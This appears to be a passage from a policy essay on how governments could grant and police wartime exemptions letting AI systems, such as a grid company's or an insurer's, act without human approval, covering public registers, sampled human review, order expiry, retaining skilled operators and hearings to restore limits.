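An exemption order should name the decision, the firm and the AI system it covers. It could let one grid company's AI system disconnect damaged lines at night without human approval, and leave every other rule on that company in force. Writing each order takes time, and an attack may hit equipment that the order left out. British officials gave up on factory-by-factory permits in both wars. A government could draft orders in peacetime. It could also let a firm act first in a real emergency if the firm applied for an order within a day, much as the EU's AI Act lets police do.

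If the government published every order in a register, firms would find it harder to believe, or pretend to believe, that the limit had lapsed altogether. A customer or a union could also check whether a company really had permission. But an enemy could use the register to find control rooms with nobody in them. The government could show sensitive entries to a parliamentary committee at once and to the public some months later, but then nobody outside the committee could object while an objection might still make a difference.

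AI won't provide the warning that tired workers did, so someone has to look for its errors. A firm could send a random sample of cases to a qualified person to decide without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose an insurer's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and a doctor needs 15 minutes to judge one. Checking 2 per cent of them would take 50 hours a day, the work of six to seven full-time doctors who could otherwise be treating patients. Random samples also miss rare disasters, so a grid company, which makes far fewer shutdown decisions, should have an engineer examine every one the next morning. According to He and colleagues, companies should decide in advance what may skip human review and monitor what people no longer check. Both would be harder to do in the first week of a war than before it.

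Those results should decide whether an order continues, because a deadline does little when the beneficiary can extend it. An order might last 90 days and lapse unless the regulator published the error rate and found that qualified people were still unavailable. This would take officials' time, and an order could lapse during an attack because nobody had filed the papers, so a short grace period would make sense. Ninety days may also be too short to reveal some errors. If software refuses a patient a scan that would have found a tumour, the patient may not know for a year, so a regulator should not treat a lack of reported errors in the first 90 days as proof of safety.

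Keeping people able to do the work would probably be the greatest burden. A grid company with 40 qualified operators might have to keep ten whom the army wanted, give them real decisions to make every week, and continue training new operators. The army would object, with some reason. If the company could do only part of this, the colonoscopy evidence suggests protecting the training places first, since experienced operators may keep their skills for some months without regular practice.

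Finally, someone outside the firm and the ministry needs a right to demand that the limit be restored. British unions had a written promise and the power to strike, but patients and electricity customers usually have neither. A law could let a patients' association or a professional body require a hearing at which the firm had to justify its order, and go to court if the regulator refused to hold one. Wartime hearings would take up managers' and judges' time, and evidence about a grid's weak points would have to stay secret. The order could remain in force until the hearing ended. A doctors' organisation would also be defending its members' jobs, as the engineers were in 1919, when women bore much of the harm from restoration. That is a good reason to give patients the same right, since some may prefer the software if it proves faster and no less accurate.
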